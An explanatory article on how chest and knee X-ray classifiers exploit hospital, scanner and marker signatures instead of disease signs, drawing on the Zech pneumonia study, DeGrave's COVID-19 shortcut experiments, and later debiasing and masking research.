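Hospitals differ in their equipment and in how ill their patients are, so the signature that a hospital's equipment leaves in an image can help a network predict disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

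They trained one DenseNet-121 on each of the first two collections and another on both, then tested all three on new images:

| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both together | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on the combined test images but 0.805 and 0.733 on the two hospitals' images separately. A rule that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. The formula above gives the same figure, because about 92% of the test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without.

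We can also work out how the networks ranked pairs of images from different hospitals. The combined AUC is an average over all pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without. About 18% of these pairs lie within Mount Sinai, 6% lie within the NIH, and the other 75% combine the two. Subtracting the within-hospital pairs leaves the following success rates for mixed pairs:

| Trained on | Mixed pairs ranked correctly |
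|---|---|
| NIH | 79% |
| Mount Sinai | 89% |
| Both | 98% |

Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would also get 98% of the mixed pairs right. The network trained on both collections did no better, which fits the explanation that it had learned to recognise the hospital.

But the network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned which hospital had more pneumonia, and it still ranked 89% of the mixed pairs correctly. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff used for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. These patients' lungs may really have looked worse. The network may also have learned from the Mount Sinai images that some kinds of scan go with pneumonia. Either way, a network could reach much of the high combined score without learning which hospital had more pneumonia.

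The network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on the combined test and 0.815 on the Indiana images, which was still the highest of the three Indiana scores. The combined test therefore overstated how well the network would do elsewhere, but the results don't show that the extra data made it worse. Only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the margin of error is about 0.07 either way.

Zech and colleagues isolated the effect of prevalence by building training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the division of the cases between the hospitals changed. The third column below applies the formula for a rule that goes by hospital alone:

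| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network's AUC on both hospitals | Network's AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did about equally well inside and outside the training hospitals when the rates were equal. Making the rates unequal improved its performance inside those hospitals and apparently worsened it outside. The differences between the Indiana scores are uncertain for the same reason as before, but the growing gap between the last two columns is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital an image came from to make their predictions.

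Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right on 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Metal tokens that mark the patient's left or right side were especially useful, but removing them would probably not have been enough to hide an image's source. When the researchers divided the network's last feature map into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each sufficient to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. These regions are not fully independent, because their receptive fields overlap.

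Images from a single hospital can also carry different signatures. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. A doctor would take this difference into account too. But the doctor already knows where the patient is, so a network that bases its answer on the department gives the doctor no new information.

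### COVID-19 and the extreme case

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another. A classifier that uses only the source can then separate the classes perfectly, with an AUC of 1. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated networks trained on such data. Their first dataset combined 408 positive images, many of them from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their second took both classes from the Valencia region of Spain, but still from separate collections.

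Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Training on the second dataset and testing on the first also produced a large drop, so using hospitals from one region did not solve the problem. Using simpler networks did not solve it either. The gap remained when the researchers counted as positive only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. They checked this because many patients with COVID-19 have normal X-rays, and the two datasets might have defined a positive case differently.

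To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues combined attribution maps with a pair of networks that learned to make negative images look positive and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of COVID-19, but also the side markers and the edges of the image. They then ran conflict tests by editing X-rays directly. When they swapped the side markers of one positive and one negative X-ray, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

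Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they usually appear in the positive collection, raised the odds of a positive prediction about 700 times. Because these edits don't change the lungs, they separate the signature from the disease much more cleanly than a drop in accuracy does. They show that the cues affect predictions for these images, but not how much of the overall performance depends on them.

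### Beer, beans and knees

A different kind of control is to train a network to predict a label with no plausible connection to the image. Researchers at Dartmouth Health trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the networks as surprisingly accurate, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 commentary, describes the accuracy for beans as moderate.

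The researchers attribute the results to confounders such as X-ray equipment and the marks of particular clinics. Eating habits differ between regions, so a network that recognises the clinic can predict them better than chance. A network could also learn the year of the X-ray. The researchers tried to remove such cues but had little success, because the network switched to others.

The knee itself may also carry some of the information. On average, men have larger knees than women and drink more beer. A network that estimates sex from bone size would be using real anatomy, and its predictions might hold up in other hospitals, but they wouldn't be evidence of a direct link between beer and knees. The experiment is a good reason not to treat successful prediction as a medical discovery, but it can't show by itself how much of the accuracy comes from the clinics. Comparing patients of the same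 sex, age and weight at the same clinic would come closer to showing that.

### Whether outside tests and debiasing solve the problem

Testing a network at another hospital reveals that it relies on a cue only if the cue stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, as well as whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front. If hospitals everywhere tend to use one direction for sicker patients, a network that relies on the direction will pass a test at another hospital.

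A network's accuracy can also drop for reasons other than a change of hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first and 0.67 on the second, which covered a longer period. Both sets came from the same institution, so a different hospital's signature cannot explain the drop.

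Choosing another architecture does not seem to help much. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a comparison across four public X-ray collections in which no architecture was consistently robust when the collection changed. In the Physics World article *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek likewise said that better data had made far more difference than new architectures. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases.

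Zech and colleagues' experiment with equal rates supports this advice, but balancing hospitals leaves differences between wards, scanners and patients. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a 2026 review of AI in orthopaedics, describes networks that seemed to predict hip fractures, but whose performance collapsed when researchers balanced the patient and hospital variables.

When researchers know the cue, they can also train against it. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a specialist network guided the internal layers of another network during training. The training images contained planted cues that always matched the label. On test images where the cues no longer predicted the label, the resulting network did about as well as one trained on clean data, or better. The method worked well on planted cues, but a hospital's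 signature is harder to isolate and may include cues that nobody has thought of.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) examines a natural cue, the view from which an X-ray is taken. The researchers trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs and varied how strongly the view predicted it, in ten steps from 0.50 to 0.95. They then tested the networks on real X-rays and on counterfactuals, which are artificially altered versions of the same images. As the link grew stronger, the AUC fell towards chance on the counterfactuals but declined more slowly on the original images, so a test on the originals alone would have understated the problem.

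Adding counterfactuals to the training images reduced reliance on the view without making the networks worse at detecting fluid. The researchers used a separate image generator for the final check, so that a network could not pass by adapting to the quirks of the generator it had trained with. This is some of the better evidence that debiasing can work on real X-rays, although it again concerns a single cue they had identified beforehand.

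When researchers don't know which cues a network uses, they can cover parts of the image and test how well the network still performs. *Mask of Truth* (2025) found strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays this way. The accuracy figures for glaucoma, an eye disease, showed no such signs, but the researchers caution that a network can focus on the right region and still use the wrong feature in it.

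Covering the relevant region can also leave a result that is hard to explain. In *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs for Five-Year Prediction* (2026), a network predicted from one X-ray whether a patient would need a knee replacement within five years, with an AUC of 0.837. Blacking out the joint lowered the AUC only to 0.800, and blanking the remaining text and markers changed it by less than 0.001. The markers evidently did not explain the remaining performance, but the rest of the image could still reveal the clinic, the scanner, the patient's weight or the shape of the bones. Weight and bone shape might legitimately predict a knee replacement, and masking cannot separate their effect from that of the scanner.
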